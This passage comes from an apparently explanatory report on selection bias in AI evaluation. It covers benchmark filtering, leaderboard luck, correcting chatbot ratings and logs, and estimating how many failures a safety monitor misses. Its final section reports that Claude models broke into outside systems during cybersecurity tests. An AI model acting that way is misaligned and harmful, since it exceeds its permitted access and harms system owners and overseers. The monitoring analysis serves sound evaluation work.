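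The other problem is bad questions. Five people had labelled each MNLI question, and the filter favoured questions on which they disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Even a few wrong answer keys can matter a lot after filtering. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model correctly answers 90% of the others. It is marked wrong on 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. If the filter keeps only those 145 questions, the faulty ones rise from 5% of the test to 34%, and a perfect model would score only 66%.

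### Questions that models refused

Filtering test items by how some models answer them can also inflate those models' scores. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese test of whether models resist unethical medical requests. Language models wrote 3,350 harmful questions, and five other models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, answered them. The researchers kept the 1,935 questions that at least two of the five refused, then turned them into longer conversations that lead up to the harmful request.

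The filter was meant to keep only questions that a model ought to refuse. But it uses refusal to identify harmful questions, and refusal is also what the benchmark measures. It would have dropped a harmful question that four of the five models answered, although those answers reveal a serious weakness.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the filtering families had gained an advantage. They compared 15 models from those families with three from other families (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2) on a safety scale from 1 to 10.

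| Family | Models | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outside the filter | 3 | 6.17 |

The filtering families averaged about 1.1 points more than the three outside models. The difference was not significant in one test (p = 0.30), but its bootstrap interval ran from 0.03 to 2.11, which just excludes zero. With so few outside models, the comparison could easily miss a real advantage.

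Liu and colleagues argue that a systematic advantage would have put all five families above the outsiders, and that Claude and GPT models are simply safer. It's plausible that those models are safer, but an advantage could help a family without lifting it above the outsiders. For example, the filter could have raised Gemini's score from 5.2 to 5.66 and still left it below the outside average. The researchers also note that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model used in both the filter and the evaluation, scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1. That doesn't rule out an advantage either, because Opus may be safer for other reasons.

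Testing the models on the 1,415 rejected questions too would better show whether the filter helped the families whose models did the filtering. Every model will probably score higher on the kept questions than on the rejected ones, since the kept ones are easier to recognise as harmful. If the gap is larger for the filtering families than for the other families, the filter has helped them. This comparison works even when some families are safer than others, because it compares each model's score on the kept questions with its own score on the rejected ones.

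### What Humanity's Last Exam scores mean

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a similar filter on a much larger scale. Experts in many fields submitted difficult questions, and leading models tried to answer them. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly, and these went on to human review. The final benchmark has 2,500 questions.

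A score is the share of these 2,500 questions that a model answers correctly. It doesn't estimate how many expert-level questions the model could answer, because the filter removed questions that were easy for earlier models. The 70,000 attempts wouldn't provide that estimate either, because contributors tried to write questions that models would fail.

Phan and colleagues say that low scores are "partially by design". The first models tested still scored above zero, partly because a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time can fail it during filtering and get it right later. Small gains near zero are therefore weak evidence of progress. Larger gains show that newer models can answer questions that older ones got wrong. Phan and colleagues caution that even a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research independently, because the exam consists of closed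 questions with known answers.

Comparisons between models released well after the filtering are fairer than comparisons with the models used for it. They are fair only if the models took the same version of the exam, and the maintainers have changed the questions more than once. In April 2025, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. This makes sense for a test of knowledge and reasoning, but because it removes questions on which search helped, the remaining ones may understate how much search helps in general.

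In September 2026 the maintainers released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated edition of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back, according to Scale Labs' page on the exam. An unchanged model could therefore score lower on the new edition. The new edition is meant for when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which faulty questions prevent further gains. To connect the two editions, the maintainers could run the same models on both and report the difference in scores.

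### The winner's curse on leaderboards

A leaderboard selects on results even if it publishes every score, because people pay most attention to the top one. Each score depends partly on the model's ability and partly on luck in which tasks the benchmark includes. The top model has probably had more luck than the others, so its score tends to overstate its ability. This effect, called the winner's curse, is strongest when many models are close in ability and the benchmark has few tasks.

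Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the overstatement by resampling. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, their method works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, with replacement, and rank all the models on them.
2. Subtract the top model's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because smaller samples are noisier, and subtract the result from the published top score.

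The samples are smaller than the benchmark because ordinary resampling changes the order of equally able models too rarely. One of two such models will usually be ahead by luck, and ordinary resampling treats that lead as real. In a smaller sample, the noise is large compared with the lead, so the models change order more often.

The method lowers the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3% in a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test with 173 entries. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in the leading group, where the data can't establish a clear order.

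Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for a LiveBench instruction-following test with only 50 tasks. Halving the expected overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The method reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations where the true scores were known, it reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error (root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55, because the method removes the average effect of selection and can't correct for a particular winner's luck.

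The method needs the task-by-task results of every model that could have won. Xu and colleagues warn that selective reporting can add bias that the method doesn't correct.

### Scores that companies did not publish

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

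Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck could contribute to a score. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference was well within the margins of error of about 20 points on each score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

The researchers also simulated how much testing more versions raises the best score, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the detailed account reports about 50 points from testing 20.

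A margin of error of 20 points corresponds to a standard error of about 10. If a company tested 27 identical versions of a model with independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 20 points above their true level by luck alone. If the versions also differed in true quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 28 points above the average. Half of that gain would be real, because a version that scores well is also likely to be better. Private testing can therefore help a company choose a better model while exaggerating how good that model is.

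Shrinkage can remove the exaggeration on average. It pulls each score towards the average of its group:

adjusted score = average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (score − average),

where τ is the standard deviation of true quality and s is the standard error. Here both are 10, so the best version's 28-point lead shrinks to 14. The 37% retry rate for the attack prompts follows the same logic, since it lies between the 100% that the team observed and the pool's average of 6.8%.

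This adjustment depends on the average and spread of all 27 versions' scores, so only someone who knows those scores can calculate it. Inferring the withheld scores from the published ones is unreliable, as the Heckman fits to published benchmark tables described earlier show. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once.

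The leaderboard could also let companies test versions privately, then start a new vote count for the one they choose to release. Votes from the private tests would not count towards the public score, so luck in those votes could not inflate it. This would require more votes, and the version on the leaderboard would have to be the one the public can use, which Singh and colleagues found the site did not guarantee.

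## What do user ratings and usage logs say about a deployed model?

User ratings and usage logs describe the people who chose a model and the conversations they chose to rate, so estimating the model's failure rate from them also requires other data. People make three choices before a rating exists: whether to use the service, which of its models to use, and which conversations to rate. Correcting for one choice doesn't correct for the other two. In the ratings example, an operator who graded all 10,000 conversations would no longer depend on ratings, but the 10% failure rate would still apply only to the people who came to that chatbot and to what they asked it.

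### Which conversations people rate

Morandi and Viswanathan, two researchers at Cisco, correct ratings in four steps:

1. Software converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar prompts into topics.
2. A response model estimates how often users rate the answers in each topic.
3. A quality model estimates the share of good answers in each topic, pulling the estimates for topics with few ratings towards the average of all topics.
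4. The method averages the topic estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all answers instead of its share of ratings.

The basic form of this method is the weighting by topic from the first section, with some smoothing, and it has the same weakness. Other versions allow separate rating rates for good and bad answers. Because the ratings alone can't identify those rates, the most accurate version adds informative priors, which are the values the analyst roughly expects before seeing the data. These priors put the rating rate for good answers near 7% and k, the rating rate for bad answers divided by the rate for good ones, near 2.5.

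The test used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored answers from several language models. Morandi and Viswanathan took 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The clustering algorithm found 18 topics but could not place 49% of the prompts, so the researchers dropped them. An operator who did the same would have no estimate for unusual requests, on which the model may well fail more often.

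The researchers simulated which answers users would rate. For each topic, they first drew a rating rate for good answers between 2% and 12% and a value of k between 1 and a chosen maximum. The table gives the error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of good answers. The true share was 62.5%.

| Maximum k | Answers rated | Raw average | Weighting by topic | Informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
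| 1 | 7.3% | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 9.8% | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 16.7% | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 22.4% | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

With informative priors, the error was between 4 and 13 points. With a maximum k of 10, the versions with weak priors were off by 22 to 33 points. The paper's abstract gives the raw average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the lowest error in the detailed results is 2.5 points, when satisfaction doesn't affect who rates.

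The simulation favoured the priors because it drew rates evenly between 2% and 12%, which average 7%, exactly the centre of the prior. Even so, the informative priors in the top and bottom rows were only about as accurate as ignoring the ratings and guessing 50%, which would have been off by 12.5 points in every row.

In 50 repeat simulations with a maximum k of 10, the method's 95% intervals always contained the true share of good answers, but their median width was 40 percentage points. An interval that wide around the typical estimate of 57% doesn't show whether most answers are good.

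Real ratings are also scarcer than the simulated ones. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, clicked thumbs up or thumbs down in only about 2% of conversations. Morandi and Viswanathan do cite one real deployment, where quality was estimated at 34% from the raw ratings and 83% after a correction. But because the 83% is also an estimate, the gap doesn't show whether the correction was right.

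### Can a dashboard supply the priors?

As an earlier section explained, an operator who sets these priors from the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down has to guess the chatbot's quality, and Morandi and Viswanathan suggest the shortcut of assuming that half of all answers are good. If q is the true share of good answers, the ratio on the dashboard is

thumbs down / thumbs up = k × (1 − q)/q.

If we assume that q is 50%, this ratio equals k. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that an error in this assumption doesn't matter much. If the dashboard shows two thumbs down for every thumbs up, a q between 30% and 70% gives a k between 0.9 and 4.7. They describe this range as comfortably inside one standard deviation of the prior, but one standard deviation around 2.5 runs from about 1.4 to 4.6, so both ends fall outside it. A commercial chatbot may also do better than 70%. If 80% of its answers were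 good, the same dashboard would imply a k of 8.

The shortcut would have worked reasonably well in the UltraFeedback simulation. With a maximum k of 10, the simulated ratings imply a rating rate of 8.7% for good answers and a k of 2.8, both close to the priors because the true share of good answers, 62.5%, was not far from half. Morandi and Viswanathan also cite industry surveys that put the ratio of negative to positive feedback between 1.5 and 6, but that ratio likewise depends on both answer quality and users' willingness to respond.

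The problem also affects feedback that people write during conversations. *WildFeedback* (2024) searched 148,715 multi-turn chatbot conversations for messages such as "thank you" or "revise it". It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, a ratio of 2.5. If users were satisfied in half of all the conversations, dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely as satisfied users to say so, or ten times as likely if users were satisfied in 80%. Some of the "dissatisfied" users may have been content, since asking for a revision is a normal part of writing with a chatbot.

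Written feedback is more plentiful than clicks, appearing in 12.8% of these conversations, but users have to send a second message to give it. About a third of the Cider Chat conversations had only one user message. In such a log, a user who got the right answer and left looks the same as one who gave up.

Morandi and Viswanathan expect the priors to stay valid for new versions of a model as long as the rating buttons don't change. The priors also stay valid only if the new version attracts people with the same rating habits, which is doubtful when users can choose between models.

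### Which model people choose

Suppose two models summarise articles. Model A writes a short summary 80% of the time and model B 20% of the time. Half of the users are lenient and half are strict, and the table shows how often each group approves of a summary.

| Summary | Lenient users | Strict users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Long | 80% | 40% | 60% |

If everyone used A, the approval rate would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68%. If everyone used B, it would be 62%. But suppose four fifths of the lenient users choose B and four fifths of the strict users choose A. The log then shows 56% approval for A and 74% for B, even if every user rates every summary.

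Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources of data to deal with this problem. A large log records what people chose and how they scored it. A small experiment assigns models at random and collects scores. A replay runs each model again on stored inputs to see what it would have written. The method makes five assumptions:

- Chance alone decides which model each person gets in the experiment.
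- The replayed outputs are what the models would have written in use, and the experiment contains scores for outputs like them.
- People score a given output in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after a company switches everyone to one model.
- Once the input and the model are fixed, the user's unrecorded traits do not affect the output.
- The inputs in the experiment come from the population that the evaluator wants to describe.

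Under these assumptions, Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replay identify each model's average score. For a given input, it is

Σ P(model writes output m) × (average score of m in the experiment),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The evaluator then averages over inputs. In the example, random assignment gives lenient and strict users the same mix of summaries, so the experiment finds the correct approval rates of 70% and 60%. The replay shows how often each model writes a short summary, and combining the two gives 68% for A and 62% for B. The log does not appear in the formula. It can reduce the error in the estimated scores, but no amount of it can replace the experiment.

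The theorem covers only models that were in the experiment. A simpler way to identify the quality of each of these models is to average the scores in its randomly assigned group, which requires no replay. For these models, the advantage of replay is precision, because one score for a short summary helps to evaluate every model that writes short summaries.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods of using the data. In one benchmark, 20 systems summarized 48 news articles, and a language model scored the summaries. The summaries were real, but they simulated the log and the experiment by resampling the scores. Jin and Syrgkanis measured regret, the average loss from recommending the system that looks best for an article instead of the one that is best. The table gives regret in points out of 100 for three of the methods.

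| Scores in the log | Scores in the experiment | Log only | Experiment only | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 1.23 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 1.23 | 1.18 | 1.20 |

The log seems to help when the experiment has only 20 scores but not when it has 200. However, with 20 scores, the experiment-only method had a regret of 1.70 in one row and 1.40 in another. This method never uses the log, so the difference must be chance, and it is larger than most of the gaps between methods.

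A different method was best at estimating each system's average score. It used the log to learn a compact description of the summaries, then fitted the experiment's scores to that description. With 20,000 logged scores and between 100 and 800 randomised ones, its typical error was 2.0 points, compared with 4.8 using the log alone and 8.4 using the experiment alone. The same method was by far the worst at recommending a system for each article, so evaluators should choose a method based on the quantity they want to estimate.

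This kind of description helps only if it captures what the score measures. In a second benchmark, on software repairs, the description used features such as a patch's size and focus. These features explained 35% of the variation in scores when fixing the bug had no weight in the score, and 8% when it had full weight. Once that weight passed about a quarter of its maximum, methods that used the logged scores directly did better.

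### Why longer conversations break the method

The method assumes that users' traits don't affect the model's output, so it applies only to single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the user's replies shape what the model writes next.

Suppose strict users always ask for a long summary to be shortened, while lenient users keep whatever they get. Two thirds of the short summaries in the experiment now go to strict users, so short summaries have an approval rate of only 63%. Only lenient users keep long summaries, which have an approval rate of 80%. Long summaries therefore look better, even though both groups prefer short ones. Combining these rates with replayed first answers gives estimated approval rates of 67% for A and 77% for B, but the true rates, after the strict users' requests, are 69% and 66%.

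Replaying the later turns wouldn't solve this, because the user wrote the second message in reply to another model's first answer. The simple averages of the two randomly assigned groups would still be correct, since they don't depend on this assumption. So for long conversations, an evaluator with a randomised experiment should start with those averages.

### Measuring the effect of refusals from logs alone

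A log can sometimes serve as an experiment if chance, not the user, determined what happened. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses this idea to estimate whether a refusal makes people stop a conversation. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In one log, ten conversations opened with the same request for a cartoon episode, and GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. The log also shows whether each user sent another message, so this outcome is never missing.

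Exact repeats are too rare to supply the whole estimate, so Kireyev compares refused and answered prompts using doubly robust estimation, adjusting for their wording and for a risk score from a moderation tool. The data cover 15 models and come from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Among the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven and had no clear effect in six. The adjustment changed the results considerably for some models. For Koala-13b, it reduced the drop in people continuing after a refusal from 21 points to 3, which was not significant.

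Kireyev checked the results in several ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Three other estimators | Two of them agreed with the main one on the direction of the effect in 12 of 13 combinations |
| Allowing for repeated users | Two effects that had looked significant no longer were, including an apparent 8-point increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Possible hidden causes | In six combinations, a hidden cause would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result |
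| Labels from a second AI judge | Six of the seven losses were still significant, though these intervals ignored repeated users |

Accounting for repeated users made the most difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The interval for its apparent increase widened from [6, 10] points to [−6, 22]. Many users in that dataset kept retrying the same forbidden requests. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different people, the estimate fell to 2 points.

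The estimators all rely on the assumption that the prompt's wording and risk score capture everything that affects both refusal and continuing, which these checks can't confirm. The assumption is plausible for near-identical prompts, but they are a small part of the data. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the log had 21,400 risky conversations but only 330 closely matched pairs. Those pairs gave a loss of 31 points, compared with 17 in the main analysis, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

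Sending another message is also a poor sign of satisfaction. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to trick the model into complying. A user who stops a conversation may still be using the service, since pasting the same prompt into a new conversation counts as stopping, and Kireyev makes no claim about whether people abandon their accounts. But stopped conversations do affect the collection of written feedback, because a user who leaves after a refusal never sends the message in which they might have complained.

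### Who uses the model

Heavy users supply most of the conversations in a log, and they differ from other users. Suppose the 10,000 conversations in the ratings example come from 900 light users with 2 conversations each and 100 heavy users with 82 each. If the chatbot fails light users 20% of the time and heavy users 7.8% of the time, it fails in 10% of conversations, but the failure rate averaged over users is 18.8%. Both figures are correct, so the operator has to decide whether its estimand is the failure rate per conversation or per user.

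Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. From their earliest conversations, the most active users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks. Individual users changed little over time, but simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, mainly because newcomers had different habits. A model's failure rate could likewise fall because new users bring easier requests, even if the model stays the same.

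Public chat logs are a doubtful substitute for an operator's own logs. The public WildChat logs come from a service that offered free access to GPT models through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. Among WildChat's least active users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming, compared with 5.1% among Copilot's least active users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users.

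Weighting by topic does not make two such populations alike. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained classifiers to tell which collection a conversation came from, using only what the user wrote. For three pairs of collections, the classifiers were right 79% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the researchers matched each pair on topic, type of task, how users followed up, and length, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Some of the remaining differences may be stylistic and have no effect on failure rates. But when Suh and Chang trained simulated users on different collections, the measured performance of AI assistants varied substantially with the collection used.

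### People who left or never came

A log contains no conversations from people after they leave. If failures drive people away, the failure rate in the log will fall even when the model stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot. It fails in 40% of conversations with half of them and 10% of conversations with the other half, and after each failure the person has a 50% chance of leaving for good. The failure rate is 25% in first conversations. By the eleventh, about 54 of the first group and 299 of the second remain, and the failure rate is 14.6%.

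People who stop using a chatbot seem to differ from those who stay. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users and found that retention was strongly correlated with how much users explored early on. An operator can reduce the bias this causes by reporting failure rates separately for first conversations, since no user has yet had a reason to leave.

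People who never used the chatbot are harder to study. They may have heard that it was bad at what they needed, or their employer may forbid it. The data are truncated because the operator has no records of these people, and so has no prompts to replay and no features to weight by. An experiment that randomly assigns models to existing users misses them too. To learn how the model would serve them, the operator has to recruit people from outside its records and give them access.

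## What do reviewed, flagged conversations say about the unflagged ones?

Reviewing flagged conversations shows how often a monitor's flags are right, but not how many failures it missed. To estimate the number missed, someone also has to review unflagged conversations, preferably a random sample.

Suppose an automated monitor flags 200 of a chatbot's 10,000 conversations. Staff read the 200 and find 120 failures. The monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 60%. Its sensitivity, the share of all failures that it flags, could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, because nobody has read the other 9,800 conversations.

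### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests, where statisticians call it verification bias. A doctor may order a biopsy to check a positive result, but few doctors would order one after a negative result. A study limited to patients who had biopsies therefore leaves out most of the cases that the test missed, so the test looks more sensitive than it is. The study also leaves out most of the healthy patients with negative results, which makes false alarms look more common than they are.

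Now suppose the staff also read 500 of the unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find two failures.

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Unflagged | 9,800 | 500 | 2 | 39 |

Among the reviewed conversations, the monitor flagged 120 of 122 failures, or 98%. This overstates its sensitivity, because staff reviewed every flagged conversation but only about one in twenty of the others. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the failure rate among reviewed conversations in each group and applies it to the whole group. If T is 1 for a flagged conversation and 0 for an unflagged one, and R is 1 for a reviewed one, the corrected sensitivity is

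P(T = 1 | Y = 1) = P(T = 1) P(Y = 1 | T = 1, R = 1) / Σ P(T = t) P(Y = 1 | T = t, R = 1),

where the sum runs over t = 0 and t = 1. Here it is 0.02 × 0.6 / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.004), or 75%. The correction also lowers the monitor's false-alarm rate from 14% to 0.8%. Horvitz–Thompson weights give the same answers, with each reviewed unflagged conversation counting 19.6 times.

The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that the data are missing at random (MAR) given the flag, and choosing the 500 at random guarantees this. If staff had instead read 500 unflagged conversations that users complained about, they might have found 20 failures. The corrected estimates would be 392 missed failures and a sensitivity of 23%. An operator with a record of the complaints could treat conversations with and without complaints as separate groups, but staff would have to read some from each.

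Even with random selection, the 75% sensitivity estimate is based on two sampled failures. The 95% interval for the failure rate among unflagged conversations runs from 0.05% to 1.4%, which corresponds to 5 to 141 missed failures and a sensitivity between 46% and 96%. One more failure in the sample would have lowered the estimate to 67%.

### When a sample contains no failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in a random sample of n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. If the 500 unflagged conversations had contained no failures, up to 0.6% of the 9,800, or 59 conversations, could still have been failures, so the monitor might have missed a third of all failures.

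The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only a share s, the limit rises to about 3/(sn). Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used similar reasoning to plan their sample sizes in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built scanners, which are language models instructed to look for a particular flaw in the transcripts of AI agents taking a benchmark. They calculated that finding no flaws in about 75 transcripts is enough to rule out a flaw rate of 5% if human reviewers catch 80% of flaws. If a scanner catches half of them, about 120 transcripts are required.

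### An audit of 20,000 mental-health conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of review on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They looked for conversations in which a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash is supposed to respond with crisis resources, such as a hotline number, and a separate safety classifier can also display them. A conversation counted as a failure if the user was at risk and neither system provided resources.

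The researchers drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share data for research. An LLM judge read each conversation four times. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, clinicians reviewed it.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations drawn | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
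| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Failures | 3 | 0 |

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38% (3 of the 800 flagged conversations). But clinicians found no sign of risk in 264 of the 800, so Ash could not have failed in those. Among the 80 conversations with confirmed risk, the failure rate was 3.8%. That figure covers only cases the classifier had missed, so it is probably too high for the two systems together. Both rates describe only conversations that the judge flagged.

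To learn about the rest, clinicians reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from all 20,000, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's decisions. They found no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate over all conversations is at most 3/600 (0.5%), or 100 failures in the 20,000.

This limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because users showed signs of risk in only 6 of the 600 conversations. Ash provided crisis resources in all six, but if it failed 39% of at-risk users, it would still have a 5% chance of handling all six correctly, since 0.61^6 is about 0.05. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for a sample of six and would give 50%.) The other 594 conversations help estimate how common risk is, but not how Ash handles it. The clinicians would have needed about 60 at-risk conversations with no failures to lower the limit for such conversations to 5%, which means reading about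 6,000 random conversations.

The researchers also make a more optimistic estimate. The judge flagged all six at-risk conversations, so its estimated sensitivity was 100%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 100%. Dividing the three known failures by 54% gives at most about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. This calculation assumes the judge spots Ash's failures as well as it spots other at-risk conversations. The six conversations can't support that assumption, because Ash recognised the risk in all of them. Language too indirect for Ash may also be too indirect for the judge. Stamatis and colleagues describe one user who invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm. Ash understood the code, but the classifier missed messages written in it.

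The September batch included 318 conversations that only one or two of the four judge runs had flagged, and none of them turned out to be a failure. In December, the researchers stopped sending such conversations to clinicians because there were too many false alarms to review. The September result suggests that failures are rare just below the December threshold, but it doesn't cover conversations that no run flagged.

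Slingshot AI employed four of the study's six authors, including the lead author. The blind review reduces the risk that the clinicians favoured Ash, but the conversations are private, so outsiders can't grade them again. The sample also excluded conversations with fewer than three messages, so a user who mentioned suicide, got a poor reply and left at once would not appear in it.

### Should reviewers see the flags?

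The clinicians in the random review could not see the judge's flags. In the scanner study, Mohl and colleagues let graders of the 742 transcripts in the final test see what the scanners had found. A blind reviewer can miss a flaw buried in a long transcript, and the scanners found some flaws that human reviewers would have struggled to spot unaided, or could not have spotted at all. But a reviewer who sees the scanner's output may simply agree with it.

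Showing reviewers the scanner's output also helps them find the subtle flaws it caught but not the ones it missed, so they may record a transcript with a missed flaw as sound. That flaw is then left out of the calculation, which makes the scanner appear more sensitive than it is. A team could have people grade each transcript first without the scanner's output and then with it, and report both results.

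Some evaluators grade equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, which can leave the estimated sensitivity very uncertain. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and reviewers grade those 50 and a random 50 of the others. They find flaws in 40 of the flagged transcripts and one of the unflagged ones. The raw sensitivity is 40 out of 41, or 98%. The Begg–Greenes correction counts the one missed flaw as 19 and lowers the sensitivity to 68%, with a 95% range of about 28% to 99%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, because each transcript reviewed there represents 19 unflagged ones.

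A sensitivity measured in one setting can't safely be reused in another. Mohl and colleagues' scanners found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks, but the scanners' performance varied substantially with the benchmark, the type of flaw and the model.

### Sampling risky items more heavily

When failures are rare, most conversations in a random sample contain none. Reviewers can find more failures by sampling more heavily from conversations with high monitor risk scores, then use inverse probability weighting to correct for the uneven sampling.

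Pinterest, an image-sharing site, does this every day to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item a sampling weight of

w = C × (s + ε),

where C is the number of views that day, s is a risk score from the site's safety models and ε is a small positive constant. An item's chance of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. A language model then labels each sampled item as breaking the policy (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), and the estimated share of views is

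Σ CY/p ÷ Σ C/p,

summed over the sample. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection, and items without a score get the day's median. Because the risk score affects only the chance of selection, and the formula corrects for that, an inaccurate score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

The method would also help with the 9,800 unflagged conversations, of which staff can still read only 500. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 have a medium risk score and contain 31 of the 39 missed failures, while the other 9,000 have a low score and contain 8.

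| Medium-risk conversations read | Low-risk conversations read | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 41 (random sample) | About 459 | 2 | 27 |
| 200 | 300 | 8 | 18 |
| 400 | 100 | 16 | 27 |

Reading 200 medium-risk and 300 low-risk conversations makes the estimate about as precise as a random sample of more than 1,000. Reading 400 medium-risk and 100 low-risk conversations finds twice as many failures but loses all of the gain in precision, because each low-risk failure in the sample counts 90 times. Dobi and colleagues give similar advice. They raise the influence of the risk score only until the sample contains enough violations, and they track the effective sample size to check that the weights haven't become too uneven.

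Labelling errors matter more as failures become rarer. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the language model wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless content as violating, about half of the apparent violations are false. The two failures among the 500 unflagged conversations could also be grading errors, since a grader that wrongly failed 0.4% of good conversations would produce two on average even if the monitor had missed nothing. When the false-positive rate is large enough to matter, Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen formula described earlier. Pinterest measures the language model's accuracy on items drawn with the same sampling weights, because accuracy on a convenient test set may differ from accuracy on what people view.

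Pinterest's estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so the number of complaints is a poor substitute for sampling, at least on that site.

### Incidents that a company went looking for

AI companies also search their records for serious incidents, which are much rarer than ordinary failures. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them through an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed set.

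The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

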